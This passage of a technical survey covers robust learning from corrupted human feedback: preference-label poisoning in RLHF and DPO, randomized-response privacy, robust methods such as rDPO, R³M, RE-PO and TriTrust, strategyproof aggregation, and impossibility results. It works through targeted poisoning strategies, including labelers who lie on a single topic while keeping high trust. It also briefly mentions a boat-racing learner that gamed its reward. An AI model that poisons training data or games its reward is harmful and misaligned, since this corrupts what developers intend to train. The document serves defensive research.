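where n is the number of comparisons and ρ is again the relative condition number. The learner needs ε here to set the size of its confidence set. Mandal and colleagues have a rate of ε^(1/4) under the corresponding assumption, which is 0.28 at ε = 0.6%, compared with 0.077 for √ε. But their adversary can also alter the outputs, so the two results are not direct competitors.

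Zhou and colleagues also report that a 2024 version of Mandal and colleagues' analysis for uniform coverage lacked a factor of 1/κ because of an error in the proof. The theorem in a revision dated July 2026 contains the factor exp(2L), where L is the maximum length of a trajectory's feature vector. With ten steps, L can be √10, which makes the factor about 560.

For DPO, the bound has the same form, but √(dρ) becomes B√ρ_max, where B limits the size of the policy's weights and ρ_max is the largest relative condition number of any policy in the class. DPO builds no confidence set, so it has no way to avoid options that the data cover poorly. The comparisons must therefore cover every policy that DPO might produce, whereas pessimistic RLHF only needs them to cover one good policy.

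### Privatizing before or after corruption

Preference labels can reveal personal information, so a labeler may randomize them before anyone else sees them. In randomized response, a device reports the true label with probability 1 − q and the opposite label with probability q, where q is below one half. The learner knows q and replaces each reported label o with

(o − q)/(1 − 2q),

which equals the true label on average. With q = 0.27, a reported 1 becomes about 1.59 and a reported 0 becomes about −0.59. The correction removes the bias but adds noise, so the part of the error that shrinks with more data grows by the factor c = 1/(1 − 2q), which is 2.17 here.

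If an adversary flips a label before randomization, the flipped label is randomized like any other, so the corrected label changes by 1 on average, as it would without privacy. Flipping the label after randomization changes the corrected label by c, the distance between −0.59 and 1.59.

For example, suppose honest labelers prefer A in 73% of comparisons and the adversary flips 5% of the labels, all from A to B. If the adversary flips them before randomization, A's corrected share falls to 68% and the estimated reward difference falls from 0.99 to 0.75. If it flips them after randomization, the share falls to about 62% and the estimate to 0.49.

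Zhou and colleagues' theorems show the same difference. Under uniform coverage, the error from corruption is of order ε/(κξ) when corruption comes first and c·ε/(κξ) when randomization comes first. The same algorithm handles both orders without knowing which one applies. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the factor c is unavoidable under uniform coverage, but that √c may be enough under weaker coverage.

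A hostile labeler who uses the randomizer as intended belongs to the first case. An intruder who edits the stored labels, or a labeler who bypasses the randomizer and sends any label they like, belongs to the second. Stronger privacy requires a larger q, which gives these attackers more influence.

### Random flips and sparse errors

If every label flips at random with the same known probability q, the learner can apply the correction above, and its error shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. Zhou and colleagues prove that the error of one such method, robust DPO (rDPO), falls as 1/√n for their class of policies. An earlier analysis had shown only 1/n^(1/4). With 100,000 comparisons, these rates are 0.0032 and 0.056. If an adversary chooses which labels to flip, rDPO's error does not shrink to zero.

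Sparse errors are an intermediate case. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, developed a method called R³M that gives each comparison its own offset bᵢ. The probability of the observed label is then

σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) + bᵢ).

The learner fits the rewards and offsets together and pays a penalty λ|bᵢ| for each offset, so most offsets stay at zero. For fixed rewards, the best offset is

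bᵢ = max{ln(1/λ − 1) − (r(preferred) − r(rejected)), 0}.

When the current rewards give the observed label a probability below 1 − λ, the offset raises that probability to 1 − λ. A record's influence on the fitted rewards is 1 minus this probability, so no record has an influence above λ. With λ = 0.1, a label whose probability is 0.02 has an influence of 0.1 instead of 0.98. A formula gives the offsets, so computing them adds almost nothing to the training time.

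This protects the learner from scattered surprising labels, but not when most labels are false. On the drug topic, the 130 honest labels are now the surprising ones. With λ = 0.1, the estimated difference in B's favor grows from 1.90 to about 4.2.

Bukharin and colleagues prove their guarantee for single-step problems with finitely many states and actions. Suppose that s of the n comparisons have an offset, and that no offset exceeds a fixed constant. The squared error in the estimated reward differences, averaged over the comparisons in the dataset, is then at most of order

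(s + SA)/n,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. If s is no larger than SA, this is the same order as on clean data. The error vanishes as long as s grows more slowly than n. If the adversary alters a fixed fraction, s/n equals ε and the error remains. The average also hides concentrated errors. In the drug example, the squared error on the topic is 8.4, but it adds only 0.084 to the average.

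The theorem does not show that R³M is more accurate than ordinary maximum likelihood and leaves that question to experiments. The theorem sets λ to 1/n in a formula that averages the log-likelihood over the n records. With that choice, changing one record's offset can never improve the average enough to justify a nonzero value, so every offset is zero and the estimate is the same as that of ordinary maximum likelihood. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues, whose analysis of ordinary maximum likelihood also implies a squared error of order ε.

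### Flipped labels in language-model training

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how flipped labels affect DPO. They trained the 770-million-parameter T5-Large to summarize Reddit posts and to answer as a helpful assistant. An 11-billion-parameter model served as the true reward. For each prompt, they sampled eight outputs from T5-Large, grouped them into four pairs, and labeled each pair by the true reward. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the true reward scores the DPO model's output above that of the model before DPO.

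According to their abstract, raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points can lower the win rate by 30 points, but this applies only to the steepest part of the curve.

- Below a noise rate of 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points.
- Above 40%, ten more points lowered it by 20 to 30 points.
- At 45%, the win rate was still above 50%, so training on very noisy labels still helped.
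- At 50%, where the labels carry no information, the win rate fell below 50%.

The curve may steepen because the factor c = 1/(1 − 2q) grows faster as the flip rate q rises. It is 1.25 at 10%, 2.5 at 30%, 5 at 40% and 10 at 45%. To keep the same statistical error as with clean labels, a learner would need c² times as many comparisons, or about 6 times as many at 30% and 100 times at 45%.

Three types of noise did similar harm at equal rates: random flips, flips that were more likely when the two outputs had similar rewards, and errors from an imprecise reward model. Stronger regularization did not help and sometimes made results worse. Filtering out low-confidence comparisons helped for some types of noise.

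Gao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which 19% to 37% of crowd workers' labels disagreed with the ground truth. These rates are not directly comparable to ε, because under the link function even honest labelers sometimes prefer the worse of two similar answers. If all of this disagreement counted as corruption, Mandal and colleagues' theorem for uniform coverage would not apply. With ten features and difference vectors of length at most 1, ξ is at most 0.1, so the theorem requires ε to be at most 2%.

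Later experiments also found that more flips lower performance, but not always as steeply. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-large with DPO or rDPO on 85% of 1,697 synthetic comparisons between cautious and risky financial advice. Llama 3 70B judged the outputs against those of the model before this training. The table gives the average win rate and standard deviation over five runs. The first column is the randomizer's flip rate, and the third is the total share of flipped labels, calculated from the procedure they describe.

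| Randomizer | Further corruption | Total flipped | Method | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.8% | None | 37.8% | DPO | 60.4 ± 3.0 |
| 37.8% | None | 37.8% | rDPO | 65.8 ± 5.6 |
| 47.5% | None | 47.5% | DPO | 55.4 ± 1.1 |
| 47.5% | None | 47.5% | rDPO | 59.0 ± 4.7 |
| 26.9% | 10%, before randomizing | 31.5% | rDPO | 69.6 ± 5.1 |
| 26.9% | 10%, after randomizing | 34.2% | rDPO | 65.4 ± 5.0 |
| 37.8% | 10%, before randomizing | 40.2% | rDPO | 64.4 ± 2.8 |
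| 37.8% | 10%, after randomizing | 44.0% | rDPO | 58.6 ± 2.6 |

Plain DPO lost 5 points when the flip rate rose by about 10 points from 37.8%, a much smaller drop than in the steep part of Gao and colleagues' curve. The models, tasks and judges differ, so neither slope is a general rule.

Corruption after randomization did more harm, as the theory predicts. Part of the reason is that it leaves more labels flipped, since when corruption comes first, the randomizer turns some of the false labels back into true ones. The differences are also small for a test set of about 170 prompts, and only the last pair of rows differs by about two standard deviations.

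Bukharin and colleagues added R³M to DPO and tested it with Llama-2 7B on dialogue and summarization, with Claude 3 as the judge. It outperformed plain DPO both on the original data and after random label flips. In simulated robot control, R³M also outperformed standard RLHF on all three tasks and under every type of noise they tried. Bukharin and colleagues conclude from the results on the original data that both language datasets very likely contain a small percentage of corrupted labels. A result from Zhou and colleagues weakens this inference. They deliberately flipped about 27% of clean labels and corrected for the flips with rDPO, and the model did better than with plain DPO. They suggest that the added noise may reduce over-optimization, so a robust method can outperform plain DPO even when the original labels are correct.

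### Where the experiments leave the theory

The language-model experiments break several assumptions of the theorems. The theorems assume rewards that are linear in known features, or an equally simple class of policies, while the experiments train neural networks whose features change during training. The guarantees under uniform coverage also depend on ξ, which none of these experiments measured.

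Gao and colleagues' experiment with random flips also doesn't match the link function in the theorems. Before the flips, the output with the higher true reward wins every comparison, however small the difference. Under that link function, two outputs with nearly equal rewards would each win about half of the time.

The experiments are also easier than the theorems because they flip labels at random. A win rate that stays above 50% with 45% random flips therefore doesn't show what an adversary could do with 1%. Mandal and colleagues tested their method only in a simulated grid world and leave language models to future work. A test of the drug example would need an adversary that flips labels on a single topic and a separate win rate for prompts on that topic, since a reversal on 1% of the prompts moves the overall win rate by at most one percentage point.

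## When a fraction of the labelers is adversarial

The defenses for preference data described so far mostly judge labels one at a time. A developer who records who supplied each label can also judge each person's labels together. If 200 labelers supply 500 comparisons each, and honest labelers prefer the better answer 73% of the time, an honest labeler picks the better answer about 365 times and a labeler who reverses every judgment picks it about 135 times. The standard deviation of each count is only about 10. A single reversed label doesn't look unusual, because honest labelers prefer the worse answer 27% of the time, but a count near 135 does.

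An adversary that controls labelers also has less power than one that controls records. In the drug example, an adversary that could alter any record needed to flip only 231 of the 1,000 drug comparisons, or 0.23% of the whole dataset, to put answer B ahead. If the developer assigns comparisons at random, each of the 200 labelers receives about five drug comparisons. An adversary that controls labelers then needs about 63 of them, or 32%, to put B ahead, even if they choose B every time. This protection depends on random assignment and disappears if one contractor labels everything about the drug.

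Adversarial labelers can coordinate, however, and all give the same false answers, so a learner can't treat agreement as proof of honesty.

### Coping with a dishonest majority

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows how to cope with dishonest workers who coordinate, even when they are the majority. In its model, n workers rate n items, such as answers written by other workers, from 0 to 1. A project manager wants to find the best fraction β of the items. An unknown fraction α of the workers is reliable, meaning their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The other workers may do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave.

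The method works as follows.

1. Assign items to workers at random and enter the ratings in a table with one row per worker. Most of the table stays empty.
2. For each worker, choose a set of βn items that scores well on the observed ratings, while limiting how much the sets may vary from row to row.
3. The manager rates a few random items, then scores each row by how well its chosen items do on those ratings.
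4. Average the αn highest-scoring rows and round the result to a single set of items.

In a large project, two workers will almost never have rated the same item, so the method cannot compare them directly. Step 2 relies on reliable workers agreeing with each other. If their rows were complete, at least αn rows would be nearly identical. There can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, so the manager in effect only has to choose among a few groups.

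The manager needs to rate some items herself when α is below one half, because the liars could then rate items exactly as reliable workers would if the items were shuffled. The liars would be as consistent as the honest workers, and the manager could not tell from the workers' ratings alone which group to believe. The manager rates items only after the workers have finished, so the liars cannot adapt to her ratings.

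Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99%, the chosen items are on average at most τ worse than the best ones. The guarantee requires on the order of 1/(βα³τ⁴) ratings from each worker and 1/(βτ²) from the manager, up to logarithmic factors. Neither number grows with the size of the project. The table shows both for β = 0.5 and τ = 0.2, without constants and logarithms, along with the number of ratings per worker that they suggest a better analysis might achieve.

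| Reliable share α | Ratings per worker (proved) | Ratings per worker (hoped for) | Manager's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,400 | 11 | 50 |
| 40% | 20,000 | 57 | 50 |
| 20% | 156,000 | 201 | 50 |

The manager's share of the work is small and close to the minimum possible. The proof uses far more ratings per worker than most labeling projects collect, and that number makes sense only when there are even more items to rate.

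The theorem covers any behavior by the liars, including answering honestly until a lie serves their purpose, but it limits only the average loss. If the manager selects 20,000 of 40,000 items and τ = 0.2, the selection could still include 4,000 worthless items in place of perfect ones, so liars who only want to promote a few hundred bad items may succeed.

### A short list of answers

In 2017, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant developed a more general framework called list-decodable learning. When only a fraction of the data is uncorrupted, the learner returns a short list of answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee that at least one is approximately right.

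For example, suppose 40% of the labelers are honest. At most two separate groups can each contain 40% of the labelers, so a learner might return two reward models from the labelers' 100,000 answers. One predicts that an honest person prefers A to B on the drug question with probability 0.73, and the other predicts 0.27. If the developer's own experts judge 25 such comparisons, the majority of their answers identifies the right model with probability above 99%. Without trusted answers like these, the developer would have to keep both models.

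### Estimating each labeler's reliability

Another approach estimates each labeler's reliability while learning the rewards. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The paper, which first called the method RPO, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. The method assumes that every comparison has one noise-free preference, and that labeler k reports it with probability ηₖ and the opposite otherwise, whatever the comparison is about. Training repeats four steps.

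1. Compute the probability p that the current model assigns to the reported preference.
2. Compute the confidence that the label is correct, w = pη/(pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)), where η is the labeler's estimated reliability.
3. Train the model with weight w on the reported preference and weight 1 − w on the opposite one.
4. Move the labeler's reliability towards the average confidence in their labels.

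Suppose the model gives a reported preference a probability of 0.2. The confidence in the label is then 0.69 if the labeler's reliability is 0.9, 0.2 if it is 0.5, and 0.03 if it is 0.1. In the last case, the label counts almost entirely as evidence for the opposite preference.

Cao and colleagues prove that the labelers' estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model whose probabilities already match the true preferences. But the developer is trying to learn those preferences, so the theorem shows only that a learner with the right rewards can identify unreliable labelers. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

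On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human labelers, adding RE-PO to DPO raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 39.3% to 44.4%, and Mistral-7B's from 26.4% to 28.8%. The datasets in the main experiments did not identify labelers, so RE-PO treated all labels as coming from one person. Its gains there, of up to 7 percentage points, can't come from telling reliable people from unreliable ones. In a separate test with artificial noise in one or two labelers' data, RE-PO's estimates of labeler reliability closely tracked the true values. None of these tests included labelers who coordinate.

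### Inverting a hostile labeler's answers

TriTrust-PBRL, by Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, gives each labeler a trust value tₖ that can be negative. Labeler k prefers trajectory a to trajectory b with probability

σ(tₖ · (r(a) − r(b))).

A positive value means the labeler's answers follow the shared reward r, a value near zero means they are nearly random, and a negative value means they are the reverse of what r implies. A labeler who reverses every answer is as informative as an honest one if the learner knows about the reversal.

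Changing the sign of every reward and every trust value doesn't change any of the probabilities, so the labels alone can't show whether the honest labelers are the ones with positive trust. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the rewards are otherwise determined, up to a constant shift, once the learner fixes the scale of the trust values. The theorem assumes that the compared pairs link all the trajectories and that pairs judged by more than one labeler link all the labelers. In their main experiments no two labelers judge the same pair, so the theorem does not apply there.

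The learner chooses the sign by starting with zero reward for every trajectory and equal trust in every labeler. The first update is an ordinary fit to everyone's labels, so the larger group of labelers determines its direction. Later updates raise the trust of labelers who agree with that direction and lower the trust of the others.

In simulations with three reliable labelers and one who reversed every preference, the learner found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable labeler and three reversers, it found the wrong direction every time. Hosseini and colleagues also tested all 66 mixtures of ten reliable, random and reversing labelers. When the reliable labelers outnumbered the reversers, the learner was right about 99% of the time. In simulated robot control with one reverser among four labelers, TriTrust learned good policies where equal weighting failed. TriTrust also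 did better than two methods that look for individual bad labels, although those methods were not designed for a labeler who reverses everything.

### Labelers who lie on one topic

RE-PO and TriTrust rate each labeler with a single number, so labelers can defeat them by lying only on a few targeted comparisons. Suppose an adversary controls 80 of the 200 labelers, and each of the 80 always chooses B on the five comparisons about the drug and answers the other 495 honestly. The 120 honest labelers prefer A in 438 of their 600 drug comparisons, but the adversary adds 400 votes for B, so B wins 562 of the 1,000. Each adversarial labeler has changed fewer than four of 500 labels on average, so their estimated reliability stays above 99% and their false labels count nearly as much as honest ones.

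Estimating reliability separately for each topic would not help by itself, because B leads on the drug questions as a whole and the 120 honest labelers would look unreliable. Hosseini and colleagues describe a method by Czempin and colleagues that lets a labeler's expertise depend on the situation, but the method assumes that no labeler is hostile and uses trusted data to choose the final model.

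Hosseini and colleagues simulated a part-time adversary that reversed its preferences at random in a quarter or a half of its comparisons. The learner's trust value for this adversary ended near zero or slightly positive, so the learner mostly ignored its labels. The learner therefore has some protection against a labeler who lies at random, but an adversary that chooses when to lie can keep nearly full trust.

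### Taste, strategy and sabotage

Labelers may give unusual answers for very different reasons. Suppose a developer has to choose either long or short answers as the default for everyone. Of the 200 labelers, 160 slightly prefer long answers, by a reward difference of 0.2, and choose them in 55% of comparisons. The other 40 choose short answers in 73% of comparisons, the rate expected of people who prefer short answers by a reward difference of 1. There are at least three possible explanations for these 40 labelers' choices.

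- The 40 are a sincere minority with a strong preference for short answers.
- They prefer short answers by only 0.5 and exaggerate to get their way.
- They are saboteurs who slightly prefer long answers like everyone else, but a competitor pays them to make the product worse.

The table gives the average true reward difference over all 200 people in each case. A positive number means long answers are the better default.

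| The 40 labelers | Their true preference for long answers | Average over all 200 | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere minority | −1 | −0.04 | Short |
| Strategic | −0.5 | +0.06 | Long |
| Saboteurs | +0.2 | +0.20 | Long |

The labels follow the same distribution in all three cases, so no method that uses only the labels can be right in all of them. Averaging the reported preferences leads to short answers every time, which is right only for the sincere minority.

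TriTrust handles this example badly because it has a single shared reward and must treat one of the two groups as reversed. About 50.6% of all labels favor short answers, so its first fit would lean slightly that way. It would then raise its trust in the 40 labelers and invert the labels of the other 160. In the simulations above, the larger group always had more influence because reliable and reversing labelers held their views equally strongly, but a small group with strong preferences can outweigh a large group with mild ones.

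### The power of one strategic labeler

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies strategic labelers. Each of k labelers has their own reward function, linear in known features, and may answer as if they had a different one. The developer wants the policy with the highest average true reward over all labelers. An algorithm is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

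Methods that maximize the average reported reward are not strategyproof. Suppose answers have two features, and option a has the features (0.5, 0.5) while option b has (0.75, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and labeler 2 only about the second, each with weight 1. If both are honest, a gives each of them 0.5, while b gives 0.75 to labeler 1 and nothing to labeler 2, so the algorithm picks a. But if labeler 1 falsely reports a weight of −1 on the second feature, a appears to be worth nothing to them. The algorithm then picks b, and labeler 1 gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

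The damage can be much larger. Suppose that weights can go up to 4 and that each of four labelers gives accuracy a weight of 1. A fifth labeler would gain a negligible amount from an inaccurate answer, which also has a feature that nobody cares about. The fifth labeler claims to value this feature with weight 4, matching the other four combined, and the feature's value can be just high enough for the inaccurate answer to win. The total true reward then falls from about 4 to almost zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that one strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, even with unlimited data. The example works because the other labelers' preferences are mild relative to the maximum, so one person who exaggerates can match them all.

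### The price of strategyproofness

Making an algorithm strictly strategyproof also lowers the reward it can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof algorithm achieves only 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, where k is the number of labelers. With 200 labelers, this is 0.5%.

The proof turns the learning problem into an election in which the labelers are voters and the possible outputs are candidates. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a deterministic strategyproof rule with at least three possible winners always follows one fixed voter, the dictator. A strategyproof rule that chooses at random can only mix such dictatorships with rules that choose between two fixed candidates. Suppose the dictator gives option A a reward of 1 and option B 0.99, while the other 199 voters give A 0 and B 1. The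 dictator's choice, A, has a total reward of 1, while B has a total of 199.99.

The theorem is a worst case over all possible preferences. It leaves room for better algorithms when preferences or options have more structure.

### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues obtain this structure by assuming that the policy can adjust each feature independently, for example by making answers longer without making them more formal. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows.

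1. Fit separate reward weights to each labeler's comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Build a confidence set around each labeler's weights.
3. For every combination of weights from these sets, take the median labeler's weight for each feature.
4. Choose the policy with the highest reward under the least favorable of these medians.

If the weights were known exactly, this would be fully strategyproof. The best policy increases a feature if its median weight is positive and decreases it if the median is negative. A labeler who likes long answers can't turn a negative median positive by exaggerating, because their own weight is already above it, and pretending to dislike long answers can only hurt them.

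The algorithm has to estimate the weights from noisy labels, which leaves some room for manipulation. With d features and n comparisons per labeler, a labeler can gain at most order √(d/n) by misreporting, multiplied by a factor that is large when the labeler's comparisons cover some policies poorly. The labeler does not choose the comparisons and can't influence this factor. If everyone reports honestly, the average reward falls short of the best by at most order

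√(d/k) + k·√(d/n),

where the second term also includes a coverage factor. With ten features, 200 labelers and 500 comparisons each, the first term is about 0.22 and the second is 28 before the coverage factor. Reducing the second term to 1 would take about 400,000 comparisons from each labeler, so the guarantee is uninformative for a project of this size.

The first term depends on the median being close to the average when there are many labelers. This is true if their weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. In the example with long and short answers, the median is +0.2 and the average is −0.04 when the minority is sincere, and adding more labelers in the same proportions would not close the gap. The median favors long answers in all three cases, which is right when the minority is made up of strategic labelers or saboteurs but wrong when it is sincere.

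A saboteur who wants bad answers has no reason to misreport, so strategyproofness gives no protection against them. The median does protect against a minority of saboteurs when all the honest labelers agree, because the minority can't change its sign. But if the honest labelers are split 90 to 70, 40 saboteurs can reverse the sign by siding with the 70.

The median also offers some protection against liars who target one topic. In the example with 80 such labelers, a learner that uses the median can treat the drug as a separate feature and count people instead of labels. With five drug comparisons each, about 105 of the 120 honest labelers would have fitted weights that favor A, so A would lead by about 105 to 95, whereas B leads when the learner pools all the labels. But with so few labels per person, the confidence sets are wide, and an algorithm that plans for the worst case might not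 act on so narrow a lead.

### Does robust aggregation silence minorities?

A common objection to these methods is that protecting against hostile labelers can also discount sincere people with unusual preferences, and the example of the sincere minority supports this objection. RE-PO assigns a lower reliability to people who keep disagreeing with the model, and the median gives no extra weight to strong feelings.

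One reply is that the majority's preferences are the intended target. This argument is reasonable for questions with a correct answer, such as whether a medical dose is safe, where a sincere minority can be wrong. It is weaker for matters of taste, especially when the minority cares much more than the majority.

Another response is to change the objective. MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler, so it can't ignore a small group. But Kleine Buening and colleagues show that it is not strategyproof either. In a variant of their two-option example, labeler 1 again pretends to dislike the second feature and so appears to be the worst off under option a. The algorithm switches to b, which raises labeler 1's reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers labeler 2's from 0.5 to 0.375. Stronger protection for the least satisfied labeler increases what others can gain by pretending to be that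 labeler.

Equal weighting can also reward labelers who misreport their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite work by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that standard RLHF can do this because it implicitly combines preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its position in every voter's ranking.

The most convincing reply is to report the disagreement instead of resolving it automatically. List-decodable learning does this by returning several candidate answers. Hosseini and colleagues mention another method, Crowd-PrefRL, that can identify minority viewpoints when every user labels every query. The developer can then find out who holds each viewpoint and whether they have a reason to lie, which can't be learned from the labels. But having every user label every query is expensive, and someone still has to choose between the candidates. In the model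 of Steinhardt and colleagues, the manager's own ratings define quality, so a minority that shares the manager's taste prevails over a majority that doesn't. The method treats that majority as unreliable even if its ratings are sincere.

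## Why no learner recovers from unlimited, undetectable corruption

Every guarantee so far assumes a limit on the corruption, whether a budget, a fraction of the records or a share of the labelers. If the corruption is unlimited and undetectable, no algorithm can guarantee a useful result, even with unlimited data. This holds for bandits, preference labels and decision processes for the same reason.

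### Two worlds with the same data

The argument has three premises.

1. In two possible worlds, the learner receives identical data, because corruption hides the difference between them.
2. Choices that are good in one world are bad in the other.
3. The learner has nothing but the data to go by.

Since the data are the same in both worlds, the learner makes the same choices with the same probabilities. These choices cannot be good in both, so the learner fails in at least one.

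Suppose there are two options, each better by Δ in one of two possible worlds, and corruption makes the data look the same in both. Whichever option the learner picks is wrong in one of the worlds, so its expected regrets in the two worlds add up to ΔT over T rounds, and at least one of them is ΔT/2 or more. A learner that ignores the data and tosses a fair coin in every round has an expected regret of ΔT/2 in either world.

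*Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) uses such a pair of worlds for a seller who doesn't know what a buyer will pay. In one world, the buyer's value is 0.5 and all feedback is accurate. In the other, the value is 1, but the adversary falsifies the buyer's response to every price above 0.5. The seller can't tell the two worlds apart until the adversary's budget runs out. The earlier impossibility result for strong adversaries also compares two worlds, but there a small budget is enough because the learner rarely tries the good option.

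The argument fails if some option is good in both worlds. Suppose one of two arms always gives 1, the other always gives 0, and corruption hides which is which. If the learner knows of a third arm that always gives 0.9, it can pull that arm and lose 0.1 per round instead of 0.5.

### A budget that erases a gap

In the running example, arms A and B have average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6. In the other possible world, these averages are swapped. The adversary can make both arms look like 0.55 in either world by raising the weaker arm by 0.05 and lowering the stronger one by 0.05. The learner then cannot tell from the data which arm is better, so its regret is at least 50,000 over a million rounds in one of the two worlds.

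The corruption is Δ/2 per round, or ΔT/2 = 50,000 in total. Since rewards here are 0 or 1, the adversary can't add 0.05 to each one, but it can swap the two rewards in one sixth of the rounds where A's honest reward is 0 and B's is 1. Those rounds make up 30% of the total, so the swaps change rewards in 5% of all rounds, by 1 each time.

In the section on bandits, the adversary hid the same gap by moving only one arm, which took 0.1 of corruption per round. Moving both arms halfway takes only 0.05 per round, so the budget lasts twice as long. With C = 1,000, the adversary can hide the gap for 20,000 rounds, and the learner loses 1,000 on average over the two worlds. The unavoidable loss is therefore about C instead of C/2.

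Δ/2 per round is a sharp threshold. If the adversary can shift each average by 0.04, A appears to average 0.54 and B 0.56. The learner then needs about 25 times as many pulls as on clean data to tell them apart, but it eventually ranks them correctly. If the adversary can shift each average by 0.05, no number of pulls is enough.

### Labels that mean the opposite

With preference labels, the adversary can reverse a preference as well as hide it. The sigmoid satisfies 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), so flipping every label has the same effect as changing the sign of every reward. Suppose people prefer A to B in 73% of comparisons and the adversary flips all the labels. The learner then sees a 27% preference for A, just as it would if people preferred B 73% of the time and the labels were uncorrupted. It cannot distinguish the two cases, even though the best option in one is the worst in the other.

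The same symmetry holds when only a random share q of the labels is false. If p is the honest probability that a labeler prefers A, the observed probability is

1/2 + (1 − 2q)(p − 1/2).

Replacing p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q leaves this number unchanged. For example, if 73% prefer A and 10% of labels are flipped, 68.4% of the labels favor A. The same is true if 73% prefer B and 90% of labels are flipped. A learner that knows q is below one half can rule out the second explanation. At q = 1/2 the formula gives 1/2 whatever p is, so the labels contain no information about the preference.

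An adversary that chooses which labels to flip needs to flip only 23% of them to hide a 73% preference, which is again half the difference between the preference rates in the two worlds (73% and 27%).

The same ambiguity arises when a learner tries to infer people's preferences from their behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns the reward function into behavior. Someone who always orders fish may like fish and choose well, or may dislike fish and reliably choose what they like least. Reversing both the rewards and the planner never changes the behavior. This is true even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person for longer doesn't help.

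### Does prior knowledge help?

Real learners start with prior assumptions, and many researchers distrust impossibility results for learners that have none. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves one such result. If every function from inputs to labels is equally likely, no algorithm does better than chance on inputs it has not seen, so with ten possible labels any algorithm is wrong 90% of the time. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind such theorems misguided, because the real world has structure that a learner can exploit by preferring simple explanations.

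This is a good reply to the theorem about unseen inputs, but it doesn't apply to corrupted feedback. When two worlds assign the same probability to everything the learner could observe, no observation changes their relative plausibility. If a learner starts out believing that one world is four times as likely as the other, it will still believe so after a billion rounds. Prior knowledge can give the right answer, but the data can never confirm or correct that answer.

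A preference for simplicity doesn't reliably pick the right world either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Reversing a person's rewards and planner takes only a few extra instructions, so an explanation and its reverse are about equally simple. They also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a person's wishes and biases is longer than some absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and follows fixed habits, or that they want exactly whatever they happen to do.

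The simplest explanation of corrupted rewards is usually that the sensors work, so a learner that prefers simple explanations will trust its sensors even when they are broken.

A learner can recover the true reward only if it has correct prior knowledge about how the observed feedback relates to that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call such knowledge in their setting "normative assumptions". They note that people often agree about what others want, and conclude that people must share such assumptions without having learned them from observation.

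### Is the worst case too strict a standard?

The argument shows only that the learner fails in one of the two worlds, and that world may be unlikely. Suppose the less likely world has probability w. A learner that acts as if it were in the likelier world then loses wΔT on average. In the example with Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, this loss is 10,000 for w = 10% and 1,000 for w = 1%, compared with 50,000 when the worlds are equally likely.

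These losses are smaller, but they still grow in proportion to T. They also depend on w, which the learner can't estimate from the data. A learner that assumes w = 1% when w is actually 30% loses 30,000 on average.

Averaging over possible worlds also treats corruption as random, but a learner that looks for high observed rewards tends to find errors that inflate them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a boat-racing game on which Amodei and Clark trained a learner. The boat circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly for a high score, and lost every race, even though nobody had attacked the learner. Everitt and colleagues observe that in their examples the corrupt states are precisely the ones the learner prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random. The worst case is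 a reasonable standard when the learner's own search leads it to the errors.

### Knowing that corruption exists

*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) studies the case where some of a learner's data are known to be false, but not which ones. Its example is a survey of academics to find which department has the highest median salary, in which some people misread the question or convert currencies incorrectly. In the paper's model, each pull returns a false value with probability ε, and the false values can be anything. The learner looks for the arm whose true values have the highest median.

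Suppose ε is 10% and an arm's true values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The adversary spreads the false values evenly over two narrow strips just outside this range, so the learner sees values spread evenly between −1.11 and 1.11. The learner would see the same thing if the true values were spread evenly between −0.9 and 1.1 and the false values filled the rest of the range. The true median could be anywhere between −0.11 and 0.11. So two arms whose medians differ by 0.2 can look identical, no matter how many samples the learner collects and even if it knows that ε is exactly 10%.

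Altschuler and colleagues replace the gap between two arms with an effective gap, which is the gap minus the unavoidable uncertainty about each arm. Their learners find the best arm when the effective gap is positive, but no learner can be sure of finding it when the effective gap is zero or negative. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021), which compares averages instead of medians, also has to assume that the adversary leaves the best arm identifiable.

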